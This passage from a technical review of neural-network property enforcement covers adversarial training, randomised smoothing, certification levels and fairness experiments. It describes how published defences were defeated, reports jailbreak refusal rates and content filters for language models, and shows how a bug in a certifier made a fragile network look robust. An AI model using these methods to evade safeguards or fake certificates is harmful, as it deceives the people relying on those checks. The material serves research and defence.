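The whole process, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours. That is roughly one core-hour for each combination of image and network, even though the networks were tiny. The faster heuristic attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, or less than a second per combination.

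Marro and Lombardi also excluded from the comparison the cases where MIPVerify failed to establish the exact distance. These were about 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. If images that are hard for the solver are also hard for the attacks, the true average overestimate is higher than the reported one.

### Correcting the overestimate

The errors were small and regular. A linear fit predicting the true distance from the heuristic distance had an average R² above 0.99 on both datasets. Marro therefore proposes subtracting a correction called a buffer from the heuristic distance before comparing it with δ. If the attack finds another class at a distance of 0.103 and the buffer is 0.004, the corrected distance is 0.099. This is below δ = 0.1, so the system issues a warning.

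A designer can choose how cautious the buffer should be. Marro and Lombardi fitted lines so that only 1% of true distances should fall below the corrected ones, then tested them on images not used for fitting. The actual share averaged between 0.9% and 1.3% in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and was 4.1% in the other.

The buffer also removes the one-sided guarantee. Some warnings are now needless, and some fragile predictions still pass. The 1% rate is a statistical estimate for ordinary test images, but attackers can look for unusual ones. They need an altered input for which the heuristic search reports a distance greater than δ, even after correction, although the original input is closer than δ.

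Researchers have already broken similar defences. One earlier detector relied on the assumption that adversarial examples are either sensitive to random noise or unusually slow to attack again, and researchers constructed examples that violated it. Counter-Attack avoids such assumptions by testing local robustness directly. But its heuristic version still depends on the search working well on inputs chosen by an attacker, and the experiment used only unaltered images.

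The results may not carry over to large networks either. The CIFAR-10 networks in the experiment classified only 32% to 56% of images correctly and had at most about 18,000 parameters, while modern classifiers have millions or billions. Exact solvers usually cannot find the true distance to the nearest other class for networks that large, so researchers can only compare a heuristic search with stronger attacks and with lower bounds. If the best attack finds another class at a distance of 0.10 and the best lower bound is 0.02, then 0.10 may be the true distance or up to five times too large.

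## Heuristic enforcement: fewer violations, measured on samples

When a network is too large for exact searches, developers often aim only to make violations rarer. Francobaldi calls an enforcer "heuristic" if its models respect the property on some share of test inputs, but without proof for any individual prediction. If a forecasting model obeys a monotonicity rule in 990 of 1,000 test cases, its users know roughly how often it fails, but not whether the next forecast will break the rule.

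Francobaldi calls this under-enforcement. Like over-enforcement, it makes a hard problem manageable, but it gives up the guarantee instead of restricting what the model can express.

### Changing the training data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. To make a classifier insensitive to rotation, a developer might add copies of each photograph rotated by 5 and 10 degrees, with the original label. The network then tends to give rotated images the same class as the originals, but training only reduces the average error on the copies, so the network may still misclassify some of them. It may also misclassify a photograph rotated by 7 degrees even if it classifies the 5- and 10-degree copies correctly.

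Other methods remove violations from the training data. One of them, Massaging, relabels examples that reflect unfair decisions. A network can still violate a property when its training data contain no violations, because it fits the data only approximately. This happened with the networks Francobaldi trained on corrected labels.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

A penalty makes violations costly during training:

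total loss = prediction error + λ · violation

The weight of the penalty is λ. Suppose a model has a single output c, the value that best fits the data is 1.4, and the rule is c ≤ 1. If the prediction error is (c − 1.4)² and the violation is the amount by which c exceeds 1, training with λ = 0.4 leads to c = 1.2. Gradient descent stops there because reducing the violation further would increase the error by more than it reduced the penalty. Any λ of at least 0.8 would remove the violation in this example, but in a real network nobody knows the necessary value in advance.

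Some algorithms, including SMiLE, therefore increase λ while violations persist. But unlike SMiLE, most penalty methods measure violations only at the training inputs or at points that an attack finds, so most of the input space remains unchecked even when the penalty is zero. Min and Azizan's penalty-trained network, for example, violated the constraints when the test inputs extended beyond the training range.

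### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the same idea to local robustness, with an attack supplying the violations. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, trace it to robust optimisation, which looks for the solution that does best in the worst case. The training problem has two levels:

minimise over the weights: the average over training examples (x, y) of the largest loss at any x′ within δ of x

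The inner problem is to find the most harmful x′, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the network does better there. Training alternates between the two. A simple attack for the inner problem takes a single step:

x′ = x + δ · sign(slope of the loss at x)

Each input value moves by δ in whichever direction increases the loss. PGD repeats smaller steps of this kind.

The small network from earlier has margin = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.7. At the training input (1.0, 0.5), the margin is 0.3. With δ = 0.2, the attack lowers x₁ to 0.8 and leaves x₂ unchanged, because x₂ has no effect on the margin near this input. The margin at (0.8, 0.5) is −0.1, so the class has changed. The weight update might then lower the constant from 0.7 to 0.5, which raises the margin at that point to 0.1.

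The network is now robust at (1.0, 0.5), but training has not proved this, because it tested only one nearby point. The network is still not robust at some new inputs. At (0.9, 0.5), for example, the margin is 0.3, and lowering x₁ by 0.2 still changes the class. The update also moved the decision boundary at x₂ = 0.5 from x₁ = 0.85 to x₁ = 0.75. If some inputs between these values really belong to the other class, clean accuracy falls.

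In a large network, the attack may also miss the most harmful x′, and later weight updates can undo earlier improvements. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models. They also slow training. A ten-step attack adds ten slope calculations to every weight update, so training takes about eleven times as much computation.

### Cleaning inputs

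Some defences try to remove an attacker's changes from each input before the network processes it, without modifying the network. Feature distillation uses JPEG compression and rounding. PixelDefend shifts an image towards the patterns common in the training data.

Cleaning the input helps only sometimes. Suppose the cleaning step rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. If an attacker changes a pixel from 0.72 to 0.74, both values become 0.7 and the attack has no effect. If the attacker changes it from 0.74 to 0.76, the values become 0.7 and 0.8, so the cleaning step makes the change five times larger.

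Any cleaning step followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, so the combination cannot be robust at every input and still be useful.

### Detectors of suspicious inputs

A trained detector is a second model that learns to distinguish altered inputs from unaltered ones. It raises an alarm only when an input resembles the attacks in its training data, whereas a certified enforcer issues a warning unless it has found a proof. A detector can therefore miss an unfamiliar kind of attack, but a sound certification procedure cannot falsely certify an attack that stays within δ. The absence of an alarm does not certify an input, and neither does a failed search by the heuristic version of Counter-Attack.

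An alarm is also weak evidence of an attack. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detection system that passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases, or about 2%. That figure excludes any attacks that the system confidently misclassified. The attackers mostly used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, which a detector trained on computed pixel changes might not recognise.

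### What a test result supports

If a property fails on a share p of the inputs that a system receives, the probability that n independent test inputs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.3%, this is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher p. So if 1,000 test inputs contain no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.3%.

If a network produces no violations on 1,000 sampled inputs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 violations in a million inputs. When there are no violations in a large sample of n inputs, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million test inputs without a violation. Ten violations in 1,000 inputs would raise the limit to about 1.7%.

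The calculation assumes that the test inputs are independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one camera show nearly the same scene, so they count as far fewer than a thousand independent inputs. The calculation also assumes that the developers did not use the test inputs to train the model or to choose among versions of it.

The inputs a model receives in use must also come from the same source as the test inputs. Anderson and colleagues point out that the model's predictions can change this source. If a company screens job applications with a model, for example, applicants may learn what scores well and write differently. Test results from last year's applications would then be a poor guide to how the model will behave on next year's.

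An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. If 0.3% of inputs violate the property, an attacker trying random inputs needs about 330 attempts on average to find one that does, and can then submit it repeatedly. A directed search can succeed even when violations are far rarer. According to NIST, recent attacks that query a model without access to its weights typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

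Robustness tests are also limited because an attack can miss adversarial examples. If an attack fails on all 1,000 test images, the result limits that attack's success rate on similar images to about 0.3%. But the share of images with an adversarial example could be much higher.

### Defences that later attacks broke

This limitation helps explain why many published defences looked strong at first but later failed against attacks designed for them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that more than 50 defences published at leading venues have been defeated. NIST cites one paper whose attacks bypassed ten detection methods and another whose attacks bypassed thirteen defences.

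Many of these defences, including the rounding step above, worked by denying the attacker a useful slope. A tiny change to a pixel usually does not change the rounded value, so the slope is zero and gives a standard attack no direction to follow. The network may be as fragile as before. An attacker can run the real defence forwards and replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. NIST reports that this technique defeated several defences.

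Researchers responded with shared tests and public leaderboards. The best known, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. These leaderboards excluded defences that are hard to evaluate, including those with random components or steps without a usable gradient. However, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that researchers often assess new attacks with flawed methods, so a model may pass a test only because the attack was weak.

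### Adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

NIST counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have proven resilient, alongside randomised smoothing and formal verification. *VanillaBench* covers 186 robust models from RobustBench, published up to 2024, and the table gives their average accuracy. The last column covers only the 90 models for which the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design is known.

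| Image set | δ | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 (L₂) | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 (L∞) | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (L∞) | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, so about a quarter of test images were misclassified or open to attack. (One of the paper's captions contradicts the 75.28% figure, giving 64% as the highest accuracy under attack.) The model's scores are far above those of the easily verified network of Melis and colleagues at the same distance, both because the network is better and because the standard of evidence is weaker.

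Robustness to adversarial attacks improves slowly with scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. Data quality, network design and the training objective mattered more than size alone.

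Robustness to one kind of change often does not carry over to others. Zimmerli and colleagues found that adversarial training of an existing network improved its handling of structural variations in images but not of different colours. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Measured by the worst result across attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

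The published scores are also estimates. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests robust ImageNet networks, including recent transformer designs, on 1,000 randomly chosen images. With a sample that size, a score near 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, not counting any adversarial examples the attacks missed. Small differences between models on such a test are therefore weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

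Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

### The fairness experiment

The law school models that limit the effect of an applicant's recorded race were part of a larger experiment, in which Francobaldi compared a heuristic enforcer with a guaranteed one. He used three datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Prediction | Limits ε |
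|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 3,168 defendants in Florida | Will the person reoffend within two years? | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Law | 67,578 law students | Will a law school admit the candidate? | 1 to 5 |
| Crime | 1,198 US communities | Rate of violent crime | 0.02 to 0.10 |

For individuals, race was a yes-or-no entry recording whether the person was Caucasian. For communities, it recorded whether more than 6% of residents were not Caucasian. On Compas and Law, ε limits the change in the logit. With a limit of 0.2 on Compas, changing the recorded race can move a predicted probability by at most about five percentage points, for example from 47.5% to 52.5%. With a limit of 1, the probability could move from about 38% to 62%.

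Francobaldi compared SMiLE with CertiFair, which adds a fairness penalty to the loss and calculates it with a sound but incomplete verifier. He treats CertiFair as heuristic here, though not throughout the thesis. For each dataset, he trained five SMiLE models with different limits, five CertiFair models with different penalty weights, and one ordinary network.

He then measured prediction quality and counterfactual variation on the 30% of examples held out for testing. Prediction quality was accuracy on Compas and Law, and R² on Crime. Counterfactual variation was the largest change in output for any test example when he switched only its race entry.

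The thesis presents the results only as plots. On all three datasets, the SMiLE models had less counterfactual variation than the ordinary network. Compared with the CertiFair models, they predicted better and generally had less variation. Even for CertiFair, the measurements on test data support the statistical claim that, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of similar cases would exceed the largest change found among n test examples. That is about 0.3% of cases for Compas, 0.015% for Law and 0.8% for Crime, where the test set had only about 360 communities. The largest change found does not limit how large the change could be in the remaining cases.

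Only the SMiLE models have a proved limit. Changing the race entry changes their output by at most ε for any input in the domain, including inputs unlike any in the dataset. This does not show that SMiLE is fairer than CertiFair, because a CertiFair model without a proved limit could still have a smaller worst-case change than a SMiLE model with a large ε.

The proof is less essential here than for robustness, because each person has only one counterpart with the other race entry, so running the network a second time is enough to check whether the property holds for that person. A live system could check every applicant this way and issue a warning when the two outputs differ by more than ε. This would give even the ordinary network certified enforcement, at twice the computation. The advantage of SMiLE's guarantee is that no applicant would ever trigger a warning.

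### When fewer violations are enough

Heuristic methods have the fewest technical restrictions. Augmentation, adversarial training and input cleaning work with almost any network design, and developers have applied adversarial training to full-size ImageNet classifiers. The exact searches behind UG100 were slow even for tiny networks.

Heuristic methods also tend to reduce accuracy less than certified training does, although the losses in *VanillaBench* are not negligible. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues at δ = 2/255, the network trained only on adversarial examples had a clean accuracy more than nine percentage points higher than that of the easily verified network.

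Whether to accept the remaining violations depends on the damage they do. Francobaldi distinguishes rules that express knowledge about a domain from rules that protect people. A monotonicity rule for a machine's remaining life is mainly meant to improve forecasts, so it can be useful even if a forecast occasionally rises when it should fall. He argues that rules protecting safety or rights need stronger enforcement, particularly where regulators may demand it.

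Heuristic methods can also handle requirements that do not fit the form "Q implies R". A penalty can measure the difference in approval rates between two groups in each batch of training examples, or how far a prediction is from satisfying a differential equation. Developers can then measure the same quantity on test data.

For large language models, heuristic enforcement is often the only option. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition, so a verifier has no condition R to check, and that attackers may write any prompt, so there is no natural limit δ. Developers instead train models to refuse dangerous requests and add content filters, which are trained detectors. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.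 This is a large improvement on a particular set of attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Filters can also use a fallback, as when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that passed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. These filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. When a query gets through such a filter, nothing certifies that the answer will be safe.

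## Borderline methods and the ordering of the three levels

Francobaldi ranks guaranteed enforcers above certified ones, and certified enforcers above heuristic ones. For a single, fixed property, ranking guaranteed above certified is easy to justify. If someone has proved that a model has no counterexample, a procedure can soundly attach a certificate to every prediction. A guaranteed enforcer is therefore also a certified one that never warns.

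Certified enforcement is less clearly an improvement over heuristic enforcement. A certificate is better evidence about one prediction than a test result is, but a certified model may certify few of its predictions or, like the model that always warns, none. A heuristic model with one violation in 100,000 test inputs could easily be more useful.

### A level belongs to a property

The ranking can mislead when two methods enforce different properties. Even a single model can sit at all three levels. Take the SMiLE model that recognises handwritten zeros, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 1:

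| Property | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any two images within δ have scores that differ by at most ε | Guaranteed | A solver proved that no counterexample exists |
| No image within δ of this one receives a different class | Certified | The score lies outside the band from −1 to 1 |
| The predicted class is correct | Heuristic | 98.2% accuracy on 1,000 test images |

The certificates follow from the guarantee, because a score that can change by at most 1 cannot fall from above 1 to below zero. Francobaldi therefore describes SMiLE as guaranteed for global robustness and certified for local robustness. CROWN-IBP is only certified, but on this task it certified more correct predictions than SMiLE (99.2% against 94.9%). It is the better choice for someone who needs only local robustness and can spare the extra computation.

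Any ReLU network is guaranteed to satisfy some version of global robustness, because its slope is bounded, but the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Leino and colleagues examined, the computed bound on the slope was more than ten million. At an L₂ distance of 36/255, the guaranteed limit ε on the change in its scores is therefore more than 1.4 million.

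Guarantees can also be weak because they cover few inputs. The thesis's table of enforcers includes 3M-DNN, which makes small changes to a trained network's weights until the network behaves correctly on a finite list of inputs. It has the guaranteed label because no counterexample remains on the list. The guarantee doesn't cover new inputs, for which CROWN-IBP's certificates are more useful, although CROWN-IBP ranks one level lower.

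### How randomised smoothing works

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to each value of x.

Suppose f answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than one half. Then g answers "cat" at x and at every input whose L₂ distance from x is less than:

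radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so a normal variable has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier f consistent with p. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some may cross into another class. The share classified as "cat" falls most if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with 90% of the original cloud on the "cat" side. After the move, the share on that side is Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which is still about 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to one half only at d = 0.64. Since the proof uses no fact about f except p, it applies to networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot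 justify a larger radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius that follows from the limit. Otherwise, abstain.

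If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. To use the procedure as a certified enforcer for a fixed δ, a system issues a certificate when the radius is greater than δ, and a warning when it is smaller or the procedure abstains.

The number of copies limits the radius. With σ = 0.5, the procedure can certify a radius of at most about 0.75 from 100 copies, even if they all agree, and about 1.9 from 100,000. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Another procedure, which needs less computation, returns g's class without a radius, or abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

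### Heuristic or certified?

Francobaldi classes randomised smoothing as a heuristic enforcer, along with JPEG compression and PixelDefend, and describes its guarantees as probabilistic. There is a case for this. If a certificate is a proof, an estimate from random samples does not qualify, because an unlucky sample can produce a radius that is too large. The result also applies to g, not to f, the network the developers trained.

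Most researchers disagree. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, divides verification into deterministic and probabilistic methods and counts smoothing as probabilistic. For any input that is not robust, a probabilistic method must withhold the certificate with at least a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division when adapting smoothing to protect users' private data.

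Smoothing is better classed as certified, as it is in the literature, because the thesis defines heuristic enforcers as those that give no certification for specific inputs, and smoothing does give one. The certification still counts even though it applies to the smoothed classifier g, because g is the classifier that users receive. SMiLE and HardNet also add components to a network, and their assurances apply only to the modified network.

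The remaining 0.1% is also a different kind of uncertainty from a 0.1% violation rate on test data. The test rate is an average over inputs, and an attacker can search for the inputs that cause violations. With smoothing, the probability comes from noise that the system draws itself, so the 0.1% limit applies to each input separately, including inputs designed by an attacker, as long as the attacker cannot predict the noise.

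If each certificate has a failure probability of one in a thousand, an attacker who submits the same input 1,000 times could have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate. Lowering the failure probability counters this and has little effect on the radius. In the example with 90,000 votes for "cat", lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from about 0.632 to 0.628.

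Accepting this small uncertainty allows much higher verified accuracy. At an L₂ distance of 1, Cohen and colleagues reported a verified accuracy of 37% with smoothing on 500 ImageNet images in 2019. LipNeXt, whose certificates are deterministic, reached 22.4% at that distance in 2026, but it needs only one ordinary prediction per image. "Probabilistically certified" describes smoothing better than either of the thesis's labels.

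### Certificates that are right on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives up more certainty to avoid the thousands of noisy copies. It replaces the certificate with a test called a proxy, which takes less computation. In the paper's experiments, the proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the network and approves the prediction if the score is above a threshold.

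The threshold comes from a calibration set of 200 to 500 inputs that need no labels. The developers run the computationally intensive smoothing procedure on each input and choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves an input that smoothing did not certify. This guarantees that, on average, an attacker will change the predicted class and the proxy will still approve the prediction for at most 5% of future inputs.

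To cover altered inputs, the calibration must be stricter than 5%. The shift argument from randomised smoothing limits how much an attacker can raise the proxy's approval rate. With σ = 0.5 and a distance of 0.14, keeping the error rate within 5% after an attack requires a rate of at most Φ(−1.64 − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%, on unaltered inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues also count one extra error to allow for the next input. With 500 calibration images, the proxy may therefore approve at most 12 that smoothing did not certify.

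The same calculation explains why the method stops working at larger distances. At 0.75, the permitted rate on unaltered inputs is about 0.08%, but with 500 images the one extra error alone amounts to 0.2%, so no threshold is strict enough. Zargarbashi and colleagues report no certificates for this standard version at that distance. A version that uses many noisy copies during calibration does better.

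On ImageNet at a distance of 0.14, smoothing certified 70.1% of images and needed 1,950 runs of the network for each certificate. The proxy approved 56.1% with a single run, not counting 50 runs to determine the class. It approved 2.29% of images that smoothing had not certified. The true error rate is probably lower than this, because smoothing can fail to certify robust inputs. A second mode, which runs smoothing only when the proxy does not approve an image, approved 72.4% of images with an average of 779 runs.

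The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to about 9% of its approvals could be false. The errors may also be concentrated in rare classes. If a class makes up 2% of inputs, every input in it could be falsely approved while the overall rate stays below 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed the limit for rare classes or for a particular calibration set. They recommend the method where some errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets.

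The differences are easiest to see in what a positive answer means for one input:

| Method | Meaning of a positive answer | Limit on false positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | The bounds prove that the class cannot change | None occur if the software is correct |
| Randomised smoothing | The class cannot change unless the sample was misleading | 0.1% for every non-robust input |
| Calibrated proxy | The score passed a threshold that is usually strict enough | 5% on average over all inputs |
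| Counter-Attack with a buffer | The attack found no other class within the corrected distance | About 1% of distances overestimated in tests on unaltered inputs |

In the thesis's terms, the calibrated proxy is heuristic, because its evidence about any one prediction is statistical and averaged over inputs. It resembles a certified enforcer in that it indicates which predictions users can trust. It offers more than Counter-Attack's buffer, because its limit also covers inputs that an attacker has altered by up to δ. This limit assumes that the attacker doesn't control which original inputs arrive. Someone who submits only images of a rare class violates that assumption, even if the images are unaltered.

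### Labels that conflict within the thesis

The thesis's table of enforcers lists 25 methods. It labels 13 as guaranteed, 4 as certified and 8 as heuristic, which sits oddly with the remark below it that most existing enforcers fail to provide formal guarantees. All four certified methods enforce local properties. Three of the table's entries need closer attention:

| Method | Label in the table | Elsewhere in the thesis | Label that fits |
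|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | Guaranteed | – | Guaranteed or certified, depending on how ⊥ counts |
| CertiFair | Guaranteed | Certified in the text, heuristic in the experiment | Heuristic until the finished model passes verification |
| CROWN-IBP | Certified | Its verifier is complete in one chapter, incomplete in another | Certified, with a sound but incomplete verifier |

GloRo networks reject inputs by returning an extra answer, ⊥. This is certified enforcement if ⊥ counts as a warning. But ⊥ can also count as an ordinary output, in which case the property is that two inputs within δ of each other never receive different classes, although one of them may receive ⊥. Leino and colleagues prove that a GloRo network always satisfies this property if it checks robustness at distance δ/2, because the midpoint of any two inputs that violated it would need both classes.

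This proof needs only sound certificates, so it also applies to CROWN-IBP. A CROWN-IBP classifier that checks at distance δ/2 and answers ⊥ whenever it has no certificate never gives different classes to two inputs within δ of each other. By the reasoning that makes GloRo guaranteed, CROWN-IBP would be guaranteed too. Unlike CROWN-IBP, GloRo also limits how much the scores can change between any two inputs, because its bound on the slope covers the whole input space.

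The later chapter is right about CROWN-IBP's verifier. Zhang and colleagues combine intervals with a linear relaxation, and both are approximations, so the verifier can fail to confirm a property that holds. For example, if two neurons each compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second, the output is always 0. CROWN-IBP replaces the first ReLU with its upper line, (x + 1)/2, and the second with a lower line through the origin. For any slope between 0 and 1 of that lower line, the resulting upper bound on the output is at least 0.5, so the verifier cannot confirm that the output is at most 0.4.

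The mistake does not affect CROWN-IBP's label, because certificates require soundness and not completeness.

CertiFair has received all three labels. *CertiFair* (2022) presents two tools, a verifier for global fairness and a training procedure that promotes it. The verifier joins two copies of the network so that existing verifiers can check the result. The paper describes this verifier as sound and complete, but Francobaldi's thesis lists it as incomplete. He may have been thinking of the training procedure's bounds, which he also describes as incomplete.

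CertiFair's level depends on which of its tools the developers use. Training alone lowers the measured unfairness but does not prove a limit on it, so CertiFair was a heuristic enforcer in Francobaldi's experiment. If the developers then prove the property with the verifier, the model is guaranteed. "Certified" in the paper's title refers to proofs about the whole network, whereas the thesis defines it in terms of certificates for single predictions.

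### Having no violations and being proved to have none

Suppose two networks have the same weights. One was trained adversarially, and its developers have only test results. The other was trained until a solver proved that no counterexample exists. Because their weights are identical, the networks give the same answer to every input, and neither has a counterexample.

Both networks meet Francobaldi's definition, which requires only that a guaranteed enforcer's models have no counterexample. But the owners of the first network can trust it only as far as their tests justify, because they don't know that it has no counterexample. The definition covers only the model, so it leaves out what the owners know.

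The definition should require that a guaranteed enforcer release a model only if someone has proved that the model has no counterexample. The proof may come from the network's structure, as with non-negative weights, or from a sound verifier. Requiring the method to produce a model without counterexamples every time would exclude adversarial training, but it would also exclude SMiLE, because no theorem ensures that SMiLE's training reaches zero violation. SMiLE should count as guaranteed because the developers can tell which runs succeeded and discard the others.

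Under this reading, any heuristic method becomes a guaranteed one if a sound verifier checks each finished model and the developers release only those that pass. The loop of Zavatteri and colleagues does almost exactly this. However, the method may never produce a model that passes.

A heuristically trained network can sometimes be certified after training. Li and colleagues note that complete verification can certify high local robustness for small models with strong heuristic training. Most incomplete verifiers cannot, because their bounds on such networks are too loose.

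A model's level can therefore change even if its weights don't. The network that Melis and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples has a verified accuracy of roughly zero today, but a faster verifier might certify most of its correct predictions. A model can also move down a level if someone finds an error in the proof it relies on.

SMiLE can similarly produce a network that satisfies the property without a proof that it does. This happens if training stops when the only remaining counterexamples are false.

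### Other ways to classify methods

Robustness researchers mostly use two categories. *SoK* separates empirical defences, which have withstood the attacks tried so far, from certifiably robust approaches, which give a proved limit on what any attack of a certain size can do. This division groups guaranteed enforcers with certified ones and settles how to classify randomised smoothing. It does not show whether users will receive warnings from an enforcer, which matters to anyone who must plan and pay for a fallback.

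Huang and colleagues classify verification methods by the type of result they produce for an existing network. An exact method determines whether the property holds. A one-sided method gives a lower or upper bound on a quantity, such as the distance to the nearest input of another class. A converging method gives both bounds and narrows the gap between them, and a statistical method gives the probability that the property holds.

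This scheme fits procedures that run at inference time better than the three levels do. CROWN-IBP, for example, gives a bound from one side only, and an attack gives a bound from the other. The scheme also calls statistical results guarantees, whereas Francobaldi calls a method heuristic if its evidence is statistical. Readers comparing papers from the two traditions need to check which meaning of "guarantee" applies.

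Property enforcement is most closely related to runtime enforcement, an older method for ordinary software in which a separate program sits between a system and its surroundings and changes actions that would break a rule. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, contrasts it with runtime verification, which only reports violations, and with runtime adaptation, which may let a violation happen and then limits the damage. By this standard, a certified enforcer that returns the prediction with a warning is a cautious form of monitoring, and it becomes enforcement only if the system withholds or replaces the prediction.

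*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) requires an enforcer to be sound and transparent. An enforcer is sound if whatever it lets through satisfies the property, and transparent if it changes nothing when no change is necessary. It must also respond at every step, because a controller cannot stop and wait. For such a system, a warning is useful only if the fallback can act immediately.

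The three levels do not account for transparency, which means leaving every permitted output unchanged, although it would separate methods that they treat alike. The projection layer for a single linear rule is transparent, whereas weight projection can change outputs that the rule already allowed. A model that gives the same answer to every input is sound for monotonicity, fairness and robustness, but it is about as far from transparent as possible. Transparency cannot always be assessed for neural networks, because a method that enforces a property during training may have no original model to compare with. Loss of accuracy then has to serve as a substitute.

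Runtime enforcers can also store their past outputs, which makes some relational rules easier to enforce. Suppose a machine's predicted remaining life must never rise. If the forecast after 900 hours of use was 300 hours, and the network computes 320 hours after 1,000 hours of use, the enforcer can output 300 instead. The forecasts the operator sees will then never rise, whatever network produced them. But the network itself still has a counterexample, so in the thesis's terms the enforcer has guaranteed the rule for this sequence of forecasts and not for the model.

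## How a guarantee or certificate can fail in use

Guaranteed and certified enforcers both rely on proofs, but either can be unsafe even when its proof is correct. The software may contain errors, the computer rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact, and the property may leave out the harm that occurs. Systems that issue warnings have an additional weakness, because an attacker can try to trigger warnings instead of wrong answers.

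### Errors in the software

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three faults in Leino and colleagues' code for GloRo networks. Each can produce false certificates, even though the method seems to leave little room for error because it certifies a prediction just by comparing its scores with a bound calculated in advance.

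The most damaging fault was in the calculation of the Lipschitz constants. To find how much a layer can stretch a vector, the code applies the layer repeatedly and rescales the result to length 1 each time. It adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for most layers, but if the weights are very small, the added number can exceed the length, and the computed constant is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, it was about 6% below the true value.

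Tobler and colleagues used this fault to make an ordinary MNIST network look robust. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. The two changes cancel, so the network behaves as before, but the code's constants became far too small. The code then reported a verified accuracy of 98.42% at an L₂ distance of 1.58, where Leino and colleagues' own robust network had reached only 62.8%. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,682 had both a certificate and an adversarial example within that distance. Someone selling a fragile model could deceive buyers this way.

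The second fault was in how the code handled ties. It should have compared the predicted class with every other class, but it left out all classes whose score equalled the highest. If all scores were equal, no classes remained to compare, and the code issued a certificate for any distance. Inputs with tied scores normally lie on the boundary between classes, so they should not receive a certificate. The third fault came from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code calculated a Lipschitz constant of zero and certified every prediction.

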